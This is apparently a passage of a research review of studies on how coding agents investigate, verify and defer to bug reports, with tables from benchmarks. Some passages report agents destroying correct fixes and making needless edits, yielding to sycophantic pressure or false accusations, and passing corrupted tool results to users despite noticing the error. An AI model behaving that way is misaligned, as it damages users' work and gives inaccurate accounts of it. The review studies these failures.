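Repeated attempts may distort the scores for viewing and searching in the other direction. The analysts suggest that agents in failing runs view, search and edit more times, and so have more chances to show these patterns by accident. If that is right, the scores partly measure how often an agent had to try again. The share of edits that followed a read of the same file would be a fairer test, because it does not automatically rise with the number of attempts.

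The analysts also advise developers not to force agents to view files before editing them, but their evidence doesn't support this advice. A score of 48.2 percent indicates almost no association, and if failing agents show the habit only because they make more attempts, the habit did not cause the failures.

### Early tests and small samples

Running a test before the first edit is also a form of investigation, since it shows the agent how the program fails. In the first 30 percent of each run, tests made up 45 percent of shell commands in passing runs and 36 percent in failing ones. The other two parts of the collection showed a smaller difference in the same direction. In 56.7 percent of informative pairs of runs on the same task, the run that passed was the one in which tests made up more than 20 percent of the early commands.

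Early shell commands of other kinds were associated with failure. In 57.5 percent of informative pairs, the run with more than five of them failed. Many of these commands search the code or list directories, so they would raise an investigation-to-action ratio. In the analysts' example, two runs on the same task began by looking at the project's layout and description. The agent in the passing run then ran the failing test before exploring further. The agent in the failing run opened the test file without running it and searched the code three times in a row.

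This may mean that an agent learns more from running the program than from searching it. But the count of other commands depends on the length of the run, because the first 30 percent of a longer run contains more commands. The share of tests avoids that problem, so it is the more reliable result.

The analysts had first tried their method on 2,000 runs, and several of their early conclusions were wrong:

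| Sign | Concordance in 2,000 runs | Concordance in 77,169 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Few tests early in the run | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| Many other shell commands early in the run | 48.8% | 57.5% |
| The same shell command twice early in the run | 52.3% | 59.6% |
| Long thinking at the start | 59.5% | 51.0% |
| Testing before installing dependencies | 65.4% | 53.7% |

Testing before installing dependencies was the strongest sign in the small sample, but it fell below the analysts' threshold in the larger one. Two signs that had seemed useless rose well above that threshold.

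Small samples are unreliable here because so few runs end up in informative pairs. The full data had 12,286 such pairs for the sign about few early tests. The sample of 2,000 would have had only about 320, even if it had included every run on each of its tasks. With so few pairs, chance alone could easily move the concordance by 5 or 6 points in either direction, and by more once we account for the same run appearing in several pairs. Most of the real effects are no larger than that, so a user with a few hundred logs is unlikely to find out whether reading first helps their own agent.

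### One model against itself

Kim and colleagues made the strictest comparison while training FrogNano, their small coding model. The model attempted each training task eight times, and they looked at 1,415 groups of attempts that included both passes and failures. All attempts in a group shared the same task, scaffold and model version. They averaged the passing and failing attempts in each group separately and weighted every group equally, so no single task could dominate the result.

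Inspection before the first edit was nearly identical in passing and failing runs, but the runs differed later. Passing runs were 8.1 percentage points more likely to include a test after the last edit, 6.1 points more likely to include a complete cycle of editing and testing, and 5.3 points more likely to include any test.

The model's comments on its work were a poor guide to whether a run passed. The frequency of words suggesting planning, diagnosis, uncertainty or second thoughts differed by at most 1.7 percentage points between passing and failing runs. Confident language at the end was 7.0 points more common in passing runs, but it also appeared in 65.1 percent of failing runs.

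These results count against the idea that FrogNano fails because it starts editing too soon, but they don't rule out a benefit from reading more. The measure appears to record only whether the model inspected anything before its first edit. A model that starts with only a description of the problem usually has to open a file to find the code, so nearly every run may meet that standard, whether the model glanced at one file or read the code thoroughly.

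The result may also be specific to FrogNano, which has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. The tasks were synthetic, and for most of the training, Kim and colleagues adjusted their difficulty until the model succeeded in about half of its attempts. They also caution that the differences are associations and may not be causal.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The results differ widely when put on a common scale. Mehtiyev and Assunção's correlation of 0.68 corresponds to roughly a 75 percent chance that, of two agents picked at random, the one that edits later also solves more tasks. In CoderForge-Preview, the run with the slower start was the one that passed in 57.2 percent of informative pairs on the same task. In FrogNano's runs, looking before the first edit made almost no difference to success.

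The drop is most likely due to differences in ability. Comparing agents mixes the effect of looking first with the effects of other differences between strong and weak models. Comparing repeated attempts at one task by the same model avoids this problem. If looking first explained most of the gap between agents, it should still have separated passes from failures fairly well in the CoderForge pairs. Ability presumably varies much less in those pairs than among the 19 agents, which solved between 15 and 79 percent of their tasks.

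The 19 agents make their first edits anywhere from step 0 to nearly step 10, but attempts by a single model probably vary less. A habit that hardly varies cannot explain much of the difference between success and failure, even if it is essential. For example, a model that never read anything before editing might do very badly, but FrogNano's comparison would include no such runs if the model always read something.

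Finally, the studies measure investigation differently. Mehtiyev and Assunção count steps before the first edit, the CoderForge analysts divide by the length of the run, and Kim and colleagues seem to check only whether the agent inspected anything. These differences may explain part of the apparent disagreement. Applying all three measures to the same set of repeated runs would show how much of it they explain.

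The evidence suggests that looking first is weakly associated with success on a given task. The correlation is strong across different agents, but most of it seems to come from differences in the models' ability. Even the weak association may partly reflect what happens after a first fix fails.

*DeployBench* (2026) tests whether agents can install and run the software that accompanies research papers. Agents in failed runs spent less time inspecting the environment than those in successful runs, and more time repeating installation and build commands. Inspecting less may have caused the errors, but an agent that runs into an error for any other reason will also repeat commands, which reduces the share of the run spent on inspection.

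### Styles of work that do not track success

Agents can have similar success rates but differ in how often they look, which suggests that looking may not be a major cause of success. Badertdinov and Golubev examined 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold and whose success rates differed by no more than one percentage point. Every pair differed significantly in the number of calls, the share of exploration or the number of tests, and 58 pairs differed on at least three of the study's six measures. When they compared two halves of the same agent's runs, they found differences on at least three measures less than 1 percent of the time.

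In one of Badertdinov and Golubev's examples, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved a task from a YouTube Music library in all five attempts. Opus 5 averaged 67.2 calls, 25.4 of which explored or read the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 11.6 calls, 4.6 of which did. But in the published excerpts, one GPT-5.6 Sol command read up to 800 lines of a file, while an Opus 5 search returned at most 20 lines, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have seen as much of the code in far fewer calls. They chose the example to illustrate the contrast, so the typical difference is probably smaller.

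Shu and colleagues found a similar contrast in the length of runs. In the scaffold OpenCode, GLM-5 resolved 71.6 percent of tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 71.4 percent, but the median run took 33 steps with GLM-5 and 17 with Opus 4.6.

These differences seem to follow model family. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 154,000 runs by 38 models in one scaffold. They report that each family balances editing and testing differently and moves from exploring to implementing at a different point. These patterns held across benchmarks, including those where success rates were too similar to distinguish the families.

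However, some of the differences may come from the instructions. Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models a target number of tool calls, which encouraged them to investigate more and reason less. Given the same instruction, Gemini and Grok models often made empty calls to reach the target, so Gupta and colleagues gave them no target and just told them to use tools as much as possible.

Opening more files does not guarantee success either. In *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), Claude 3.5 opened the most files, averaging 2.41 per task compared with 1.66 to 1.90 for the other models, but success did not rise in proportion to the number of files opened. Every model usually had a point beyond which opening more files was a sign that the agent was struggling.

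In nilenso's data, the model that investigated more before editing solved fewer tasks. The runs came from SWE-Bench Pro, which is similar to SWE-bench Verified but harder. GPT-5 spent 61 percent of its steps gathering information before its first edit and resolved 36.3 percent of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 49 percent and resolved 43.7 percent.

GPT-5 probably did worse for reasons other than its extra reading. About 20 percent of its steps were failed tool calls, most notably attempts to use an editing command that OpenAI's own scaffold provides but SWE-agent did not. Around 40 percent of its runs also included no verification. The comparison shows that a model can read more than another and still do worse, but not how GPT-5 would have done if it had read less.

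## Reading the right code, reading too long and checking the result

A read-to-edit ratio counts reading the file that contains the bug the same as reading the project's license. It also doesn't measure whether a long search was making progress or whether the agent checked its work afterwards. Researchers have measured each of these separately.

### Reading the code that needs to change

A benchmark's reference fix shows which files and functions had to change, so an analyst can check whether the agent read them. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a method called TRAJEVAL to do this for 16,758 runs by seven models in three scaffolds. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and from PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in four programming languages.

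TRAJEVAL uses two measures from the study of search engines. Let F be the set of files the agent viewed and F* the set of files that the reference fix changes. Then

precision = |F ∩ F*| / |F| and recall = |F ∩ F*| / |F*|.

If the fix changes two files and the agent views ten, including one of those two, its recall is 1/2 and its precision is 1/10. TRAJEVAL computes both measures for the files the agent viewed (search), the functions it saw (read) and the functions its final change modifies (edit). In the invoice example, the agent read the two files it needed to change and no others, so its search precision and recall are both 1. If it had read two unrelated files instead, both would be 0.

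The agents found most of the relevant files, with an average search recall of 0.72 to 0.78 depending on the scaffold. Their precision was only 0.08 to 0.12 for files and 0.04 to 0.06 for functions, so most of what they read lay outside the fix. Some of that reading was probably useful. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026), for example, treats code that calls the faulty function, or is called by it, as a separate kind of helpful information.

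Kim, Wang and colleagues then sorted the failed runs by the first stage at which recall fell below half. The table shows the results for two of the models in SWE-agent, as percentages of each model's failures.

| Model and benchmark | Missed the files | Found the files, missed the functions | Saw the functions, edited elsewhere | Edited the right functions wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | 6.7 | 4.3 | 20.9 | 68.1 |
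| GPT-5, PolyBench Verified | 18.8 | 41.3 | 8.7 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, SWE-bench Verified | 17.7 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, PolyBench Verified | 38.3 | 25.8 | 11.2 | 24.7 |

On SWE-bench Verified, most of the five strongest models' failures came after they had reached the right code. This is Kim, Wang and colleagues' main conclusion, but it does not hold on PolyBench, where 58 to 68 percent of the same models' failures fall in the first two columns, compared with 11 to 25 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Many of the PolyBench failures may therefore have happened because the models read too little relevant code. The difference between the benchmarks may be partly due to PolyBench's harder tasks and greater number of languages, and partly to models having memorized SWE-bench fixes.

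The published figures allow a rough estimate of how well recall predicts success. GPT-5 solved 330 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in SWE-agent. An analyst who flagged every run that changed less than half of the right functions would catch about 52 of the 163 failures in the analysis. The analyst would also flag at most about 28 successes, if GPT-5 is typical, because only 8.6 percent of successful runs had an edit recall below 0.8. About two thirds of the flagged runs would be failures, compared with one third of all runs. However, the analyst would miss 111 failures, and the method works only on benchmarks.

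An experiment by Kim, Wang and colleagues suggests that recognizing relevant code matters as well as finding it. Whenever GPT-5 opened a file that the reference fix changes, the researchers told it that the file was relevant, and its success rate rose by 4.6 percentage points. GPT-5 had already found the file by then, so the gain must have come from what it did next.

In other runs, the agent found the right code and wrote a good fix, but then lost it. Of the 914 SWE-agent failures on SWE-bench Verified in which the agent edited the right functions, Kim, Wang and colleagues attribute 39.7 percent to agents abandoning or overwriting their own progress. In five runs, the agent wrote the exact reference fix and later destroyed it. All five fixes passed the tests when restored, so these agents had read enough code.

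### Finding the file but missing the lines

GPT-5's most common failure on PolyBench was opening the right files without seeing the right functions. Other studies find that agents locate files much more reliably than the relevant code inside them. On *SWE Context Bench* (2026), an agent running GLM-5 located the right file in 53.9 percent of tasks, the right function in 16.9 percent and the right lines in 12.6 percent.

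These percentages probably make the agent look worse than it was. It solved 18.4 percent of the tasks, so it must have fixed the problem without matching the reference lines in nearly a third of its successes, if not more. A bug often has several valid fixes, which differ more in their lines than in their files. Kim, Wang and colleagues found that successful models changed exactly the same functions in 93.7 percent of the 350 tasks that at least two of them solved. Functions are therefore a safer unit than lines for judging whether an agent read the right code.

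*CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) uses a broader definition of relevant code. For 1,136 tasks, experienced programmers marked the code needed to write the fix, including code that the fix depends on but does not change. Four models had F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.60 to 0.63 for files but only 0.31 to 0.34 for lines.

The same data show that a count of reads can be misleading. Devstral 2 retrieved code 22.2 times per task and GPT-5 only 5.9 times, but Devstral 2 retrieved about 12 lines at a time and GPT-5 about 119. Devstral 2 therefore saw less code in total, roughly 265 lines per task compared with 700 for GPT-5, and it solved fewer tasks (40.2 percent compared with 47.2).

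Agents also lose track of relevant code after they have read it. In *CONTEXTBENCH*, every model retrieved some of the marked code but left it out of the context it finally used. The loss was more than twice as large for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 as for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved more tasks. Kim, Wang and colleagues inspected ten PolyBench runs in which the agent read the right file but never tried to edit it. In six of them, the agent viewed the file about five times on average and then decided the fix belonged in a neighboring module.

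### Whether irrelevant reading does harm

If an agent has already seen the code it needs, further reading might distract it. Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the code directly, so that it did not have to search. He used 70 SWE-bench Verified tasks whose fixes change more than one file, and showed the model one of three versions of those files:

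| What the model saw | Average length in tokens | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The whole files | 25,426 | 19 of 70 |
| The code to be edited, with an outline of the rest | 8,629 | 23 of 70 |
| Mainly the code to be edited | 6,876 | 25 of 70 |

The shortest version did best, but Sam-Bodden does not claim that the extra code did harm. The difference between the first and last rows could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When he repeated the last condition with identical settings, the model solved 23 tasks instead of 25, and the outcome changed on six tasks. The shorter versions also showed the model where to edit. The model had to answer without running code or opening another file, so the test shows little about agents that can go back and read more.

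Sam-Bodden also found that a model that read source code answered 27 of 45 questions about the code's behavior, while a model that read a short summary answered 4. Summaries by a leading model and by a very small one did equally badly. If an agent delegates reading to a sub-agent, gets back only a summary and edits from it, counting the sub-agent's reads may greatly overstate what the agent knows. However, a sub-agent given a specific question might write a more useful summary than the general ones in this test.

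*SWE-Edit* (2026) reduces irrelevant reading in working agents. One sub-agent extracts the relevant code and another makes the edits, so the main agent's context stays short. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the success rate by 2.1 percentage points and cut costs by 17.9 percent. The gain in success rate is about ten tasks, and some of it may come from the separate editor rather than from less reading.

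In *CONTEXTBENCH*, by contrast, success does not fall as agents read more irrelevant code. The paper suggests that excess code is why GPT-5 solved fewer tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those two models differ in many other ways. A better comparison is between the five scaffolds that ran GPT-5. Across them, success rose as line precision fell, from Agentless (precision 0.318, success rate 45.2 percent) to Prometheus (0.195 and 51.2 percent). With only five scaffolds and small gaps in success, this is weak evidence that irrelevant reading helps, but it counts against serious harm.

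Shu and colleagues' data also show no consistent relationship between the share of actions spent on irrelevant files and the share of tasks solved. Claude Opus 4.6 spent a larger share of its actions on irrelevant files in Claude Code than in OpenCode (17.6 versus 10.2 percent) and solved more tasks in Claude Code (77.4 versus 71.4 percent). GPT-5.4 spent a larger share of its actions on irrelevant files in OpenCode than in Codex, but solved fewer tasks in OpenCode.

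In all of these studies, agents read far more than the fix required and often failed to use the relevant part. The results differ on whether the extra reading lowers success, and where it does, the drop is small. Missing necessary code is the larger danger, so a careful agent should usually accept some irrelevant reading to avoid it. The clearest drawback of the extra reading is its cost. In Sam-Bodden's test, the model used about 94,000 tokens of code per solved task with whole files and 19,000 with the shortest version.

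### Long searches without an edit

An agent can also keep reading because it is stuck. Shu and colleagues' TraceProbe reports a search loop when an agent makes at least ten searches or reads in a row without writing to a file or running a test. The name is slightly misleading, because reading ten different relevant files in a row also counts as a loop.

Besides being more common in failed runs, search loops became more common as tasks got harder. The table covers 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified, with five combinations of model and scaffold, and sorts the tasks by how long a human programmer would need:

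| Time a programmer would need | Runs with a search loop | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 34.2% | 15% |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 49.5% | 31% |
| Over an hour | 67.6% | 60% |

Shu and colleagues therefore say that search loops indicate difficulty across many runs but don't predict whether a particular run will fail. Their figures imply that 1,130 runs contained a loop and 746 of those succeeded. If someone had stopped every run at its tenth consecutive read, about two-thirds of the stopped runs would otherwise have succeeded. Runs with a loop failed 34 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for runs without one, a much smaller gap than the one between easy and hard tasks.

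The association also held on SWE-Bench Pro, where Shu and colleagues applied the same rule to 1,330 runs on 266 Python tasks. The odds of a loop were 0.64 times as high in successful runs as in failed ones, compared with 0.55 times on SWE-bench Verified. But 65.0 percent of runs on this harder benchmark contained a loop, so an alarm would have gone off in most of them. A ten-call limit that is sensible for one set of tasks may be much too low for another.

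Other warning signs were less consistent across benchmarks. Repeating the same search within ten actions was more common in failed runs on SWE-bench Verified but more common in successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro. Some signs also depend heavily on the scaffold. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 read a file at least three times within ten actions without editing it in 43.6 percent of its runs in OpenCode and 16.9 percent in Claude Code, though its success rates were similar.

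### Looking at the running program

An agent can investigate by running the program and seeing what happens, as well as by reading the source code. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 105 tasks in which agents can edit the code, operate the application with a mouse and keyboard, and take screenshots. The tasks cover web pages, games, mobile apps and the systems that run online services (DevOps).

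The same models also attempted the tasks without access to the running application, although they could still run tests and scripts. In 63 of the tasks, some information the agent needed appeared only in the application or in an image, such as a drawing of how a set of gears connects. On these tasks, access to the application raised the average success rate of eight models by 24 to 48 percentage points, depending on the domain. The instructions and readable code fully specified the other 42 tasks, and access changed the average success rate on those by 0.0 points for web tasks and −0.6 for games.

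This is good evidence that access to the application caused the improvement, because each model attempted the same tasks with and without it. The result also fits the value-of-information rule, under which looking has value only if it can change what the agent does. There was some variation around the averages, however. On fully specified web tasks, access raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate by 27.3 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 5's by 13.6. Sonnet's drop was partly due to the scoring, which did not count a correct fix if the agent had used a forbidden tool.

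Wang, Liang and colleagues also examined whether agents looked at the relevant behavior before their first edit. In a sample of 116 runs with access to the application, agents looked first in 83 and edited first in 32, and the order was unclear in one. Agents looked first in all 32 DevOps runs and in 14 of 31 game runs. The paper gives no success rates for the two groups, so these counts do not show whether looking first helped.

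Runs in which agents looked more were not reliably more successful. GPT-6 Astra received a median of 7.5 screenshots in its successful web runs and 19 in its failed ones. Across the 41 combinations of model and domain with at least one success, the median was higher for failed runs in 26 and for successful runs in 13. As with search loops, agents may have looked longer in failed runs because those tasks were harder.

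### Checking after the last edit

Wang, Liang and colleagues found a much larger gap when they examined what agents did after their last substantial edit. They counted a run as checked if the agent tried the relevant behavior in the edited application and saw the result.

| Domain | Runs checked | Runs not checked | Success if checked | Success if not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 24 | 7 | 45.8% | 5.7% |
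| Games | 7 | 11 | 16.6% | 12.8% |
| DevOps | 23 | 9 | 68.1% | 5.9% |
| Mobile | 10 | 11 | 83.7% | 10.6% |

Checking a repair can reveal another fault. In one task, a web application had a fault in how users resize objects on a canvas. After repairing it, GPT-6 Astra dragged an object past the edge of its frame and found that the object could no longer be selected. It fixed that problem too and passed the hidden tests. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 repaired only the resizing, and both failed.

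The percentages in the table probably exaggerate the benefit of checking. An agent that finds a fault will usually edit again, so a check after the *last* edit is often one that seemed to go well. Agents with a working fix are therefore more likely to end with a check, whether or not checking helped them find the fix. The mobile figures fit this explanation, since the success rate of checked runs drops from 83.7 to 54.8 percent when Wang, Liang and colleagues count a check after any edit.

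The samples are also very small. Reviewers read at most two failures and one success for each combination of model, domain and type of access, and weighted them to represent the rest. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 34 of its 36 web tasks with access to the application, so two runs represent all 34 failures. Relabeling one of those runs could noticeably change the web percentages. In 13 of the 31 game runs, the reviewers could not tell whether the agent had checked its result. Two reviewers labeled the same 32 runs and agreed on this question in 28 of them. Stronger models may also check more often.

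Shu and colleagues found no such benefit on SWE-bench Verified. They checked whether each run included a test after the last change to the source code and within the final five actions. Such a test was missing from 63.2 percent of successful runs and 58.2 percent of failed ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, it was missing more often from failed runs. This rule doesn't count a test if the agent then takes five more actions to tidy up. TraceProbe also probably fails to recognize many tests. It recorded a passing test in fewer than 5 percent of the runs in every setting, although the agents solved most of the tasks.

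Comparing FrogNano's repeated attempts avoids most of these problems. The passing runs were modestly more likely to include a test after the last edit, and this difference is more believable evidence that checking helps than the gaps of 40 points or more in *CUA-SWE*.

Checking the result after the last edit can still miss a bug if the check doesn't cover the faulty behavior. In *Core Ball*, a game in which the player fires pins at a rotating core, one agent corrected the angle at which the pins attach. After this last edit, it played through four attachments and a restart without a problem. The hidden tests still failed because the game resolved each impact slightly late and mishandled pins that collided, which the agent had not checked.

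### How success depends on looking

On a given task, more investigation probably raises an agent's chance of success until it has what it needs, after which the chance levels off. *CUA-SWE* shows this pattern, since access to the application improved results except on fully specified tasks, where the agent already had what it needed. In logs that mix many tasks, success appears to fall among the runs with the most investigation, probably mostly because those tasks are harder.

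A plain ratio cannot show where a run lies on this curve, because the point at which more investigation stops helping varies by task. When a reference fix exists, the share of the relevant functions that the agent saw is a better measure. On new work, the most useful replacement is whether the agent, after its last edit, tested the behavior it had changed. For the invoice repair, that means testing the report as well as the invoice.

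## Deference: acting on what the agent was told

An agent that tests its changes can still fail because it believed a wrong account of the problem. Most tasks start with an account from a user, a bug reporter or another agent, and the agent defers when it skips a worthwhile check of that account. Checks usually appear in the log as reads, searches or tests, so some deferential runs have low ratios, but so do runs in which the agent had good reason to trust the user.

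### Four behaviors that a log can confuse

| Behavior | Example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Justified reliance | The user wrote the module and names the faulty line, and the agent fixes it | Low |
| Unchecked acceptance | The user names the wrong line, and the agent edits it without looking further | Low |
| Agreement to please | The agent finds that the line is correct but changes it because the user blamed it | Low or high |
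| Asking permission | The agent reads the code and asks the user before changing it | High, or undefined if it never edits |

An agent that had good reason to rely on a user's claim can leave the same log as one that accepted the claim without good reason. Whether the reliance was justified depends on how likely the user was to be right and how much effort a check would have taken, and a count of calls measures neither. An agent that acted on a wrong claim may still have been justified if the user was usually right and little was at stake.

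An agent can investigate at length, find grounds to reject a claim, and still agree with it to please the person who made it. Researchers call this sycophancy. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes it from conformity caused by the model's own uncertainty. More reading could help an agent that is unsure, but not one that agrees despite having found the answer.

When an agent reads and then asks permission instead of editing, its ratio rises. Asking is the right response when only the user can supply the missing information, but Vanik's stop hook treated phrases such as "should I continue" as signs of trouble.

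### A bug report that blames the wrong function

Imagine that an online shop charges tax twice, and the bug report blames the function `add_tax`. In fact `add_tax` works properly, but `checkout.py` calls it twice. Three agents receive the report, and each makes one edit:

| Agent | Calls before the edit | File or function edited | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | `add_tax` | 0 |
| B | Reads ten files on tax rates and rounding, looking for a way that `add_tax` could charge too much | `add_tax` | 10 |
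| C | Tests `add_tax` on a price of $100, gets the right answer, and reads `checkout.py` | `checkout.py` | 1, or 2 if tests count |

Suppose that reports like this one are right 80 percent of the time. Agent B's reading hardly changes that figure, because the tax rates and rounding rules would look the same whether or not `add_tax` was at fault. Agent C's test would fail 95 percent of the time if the function were at fault, and would always pass if it weren't. Since the test passes, the probability that the report is right falls to

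(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.17.

Agent B has the highest ratio but is still deferential, because it looked only for evidence that supported the claim. Deference depends on whether an agent looked for evidence that could prove the claim wrong.

*SGAgent* (2026) describes a similar case from the Python library Requests, which mishandled lists of hook functions. The bug report suggested changing how the library reads these functions when it creates a request. The agent added a special case for lists there, which fixed the symptom but not the underlying fault.

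*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models look for evidence against their own guesses. The researchers adapted a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposes more triples, and learns whether each one fits. If it guesses "even numbers in increasing order", then 8, 10, 12 agrees with the guess and 1, 2, 3 contradicts it. The researchers divided the number of contradicting tests by the number of agreeing ones. Models with a higher ratio found the rule more often, and prompts that encouraged counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent.

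Even this ratio is an imperfect guide. With extended reasoning on, Qwen3-32B found 41 percent of the rules instead of 33 percent, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. A test that fits the guess can also refute it, if the true rule is narrower than the guess. But unlike a count of file reads, the ratio depends on what a test could show.

### Experiments with wrong suggestions

Wrong suggestions make agents less successful on a wide range of tasks. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion to the tasks of six benchmarks, usually in a confident sentence beginning "I think". Scores fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, success rates fell by 7 to 17 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from losing good advice, because the wrong suggestion replaced whatever the original reporter had suggested. But two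 of three Gemini models recovered almost fully when they were instructed to ignore that specific suggestion, so the suggestion itself probably caused most of their drop.

The average number of turns hardly changed, so the length of a run would not have revealed the problem. Wu and colleagues did not count checks or report reads and edits separately, so it is unclear whether the ratio changed. They had a model label where agents disagreed or complied with the user. Disagreement was concentrated in successful runs and compliance in failed ones. In 54 to 89 percent of the compliant cases, depending on the model, the agent accepted the suggestion as fact without evaluating it. In 2 to 19 percent, it expressed doubt but complied anyway. Agents therefore seem to have accepted suggestions unchecked more often than they agreed to please the user.

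Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, come closest to relating investigation to deference. They gave three models lists of suspected bug locations from automatic bug-finding programs. For each of 18 combinations of model and bug-finding program, they compared runs with and without a list on the same bugs. Agents with a list opened fewer files before their first edit in 15 of the combinations. When the list contained no correct location, success fell in 16 of the 18.

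In 1,665 runs the list was completely misleading, and agents took it as their starting point in 83 percent of them. Many later recovered and reached relevant code, but the rate differed by model:

| Model | Files opened before the first edit, without a list | Recovered after starting from a misleading list |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4 Flash | 3.7 to 5.0 | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.0 to 4.1 | 86% |
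| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2.0 to 2.2 | 45% |

The models that usually read more before editing also recovered more often. However, this compares only three models, and they differ in ability. An agent that opens more files is also more likely to come across the right one, whether or not it doubts the list.

In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave five models 538 faulty Python programs with a correct diagnosis, a wrong one or none. All five did best with the correct diagnosis, and the three open-weight models did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none. Yet when asked separately whether the wrong diagnoses were correct, the models mostly answered no. The models had no tools, so they could not have investigated. The diagnosis was also given as an instruction, so some models may have followed it for that reason and not because they judged it correct.

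Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested six models as agents on 24 tasks that involved avoiding dangerous websites, online scams and unsafe code. Good advice from another model raised average success from about 71 to 91 percent, and bad advice cut it to about 31 percent. When asked to rate the advised actions, the models could generally tell good from bad. The study measured outcomes, not how often agents checked the advice. In the coding tasks, agents could read the code but couldn't make the most decisive check, which was to run it.

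Agents can also defer to the results of their own investigation. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports tests in which web searches, sub-agents and code execution returned corrupted results. Some agents questioned a result, and even mentioned the correct value, but still gave the user the corrupted answer. The call that returned the corrupted result would raise the agent's investigation-to-action ratio.

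### When agents find the evidence and give way

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues tested what agents do when a bug report describes a problem that has already been fixed. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), they applied the correct fix to 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks before the agent started. Agents still made unnecessary changes to the code in 35 to 65 percent of cases.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduced or tried to reproduce the reported problem before editing in 42.5 percent of its runs. The published rates imply that it left the code unchanged in 75 percent of those runs and 57 percent of the others. This gap may exaggerate the benefit of checking, because when an agent never edits, any attempt to reproduce the problem counts as coming before an edit, however late it comes.

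Changing the instructions gives better evidence about cause:

| Instruction to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reproduced before editing | Realized the bug was already fixed | Left the code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 42.5% | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 70.0% | 79.5% | 65.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no changes | 81.5% | 81.0% | 80.5% |

Telling the agent to check made it check much more often but hardly changed how often it left the code alone. That rate improved only when the instructions explicitly allowed it to do nothing. A monitor that rewarded investigation would have rated the agent much higher when it was told to check than when it wasn't, although it made almost as many unnecessary changes.

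Agents can also disregard evidence under pressure from a user. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely accused agents of causing a problem after the agents had completed or inherited correct work. The agents could not access the facts that would settle the accusation, so the right response was to keep the work and ask for evidence. Of the 14 models, Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work least often, in 12.5 percent of runs, and MiniMax-M2.7 most often, in 60.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 also had the highest share of runs that made full use of the available evidence, at 93 percent, while Qwen-3.5-9B had the lowest, at 25 percent. In 59 percent of the runs in which Claude Opus 5 damaged the work, it had first cited evidence that supported the work.

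Mao and colleagues reduced the damage by requiring agents to present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. Across two models and four scaffolds, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9 to 13.2 percent. But every accusation in the benchmark was false, so the experiment did not test whether the rule would also make agents dismiss true ones.

Two studies found evidence of that risk. Gloaguen and colleagues also tested tasks where an incorrect fix was already in place, so the agent still had work to do. Explicitly allowing Claude Sonnet 4.6 to make no changes raised the share of runs in which it wrongly did nothing from 70.7 to 81.3 percent. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, found that telling agents to be stubborn made them reject valid corrections.

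Bui had more success having agents record what they had checked and how confident they were. Without the record, five Gemini models gave up correct work after a mistaken complaint in 9 to 28 percent of one set of patch reviews. When they wrote the record before reading the complaint, the rate fell to nearly zero. Writing it afterwards helped very little, which suggests that the complaint had already changed how the agents judged their earlier checks.

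### A test that would settle it

None of these experiments compares the investigation-to-action ratio between runs where the agent deferred and runs where it did not. A direct test would give the same agents each task in three versions, one with a correct diagnosis, one with a wrong diagnosis and one with none. The two diagnoses should be equally detailed and confidently worded, so that an agent has to investigate to find out which one it was given.

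For each task, researchers would decide in advance what evidence refutes the wrong diagnosis, such as the test of `add_tax`. They would record whether the agent opened that evidence before its first edit, how many other investigative calls it made, whether it edited the code blamed in the diagnosis, and whether its final change passed hidden tests. The test has to measure what agents choose to investigate before they decide, so it could not use the method in *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which freezes each run just before a risky decision to make agents' mistakes easier to reproduce.

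Using both diagnoses on every task would avoid a problem in Shi and colleagues' data, where the lists were more often right about easy bugs. Without a list, GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 79.2 percent of the bugs for which one program's first suggestion was correct, but 63.0 percent of those for which all the program's suggestions were wrong.

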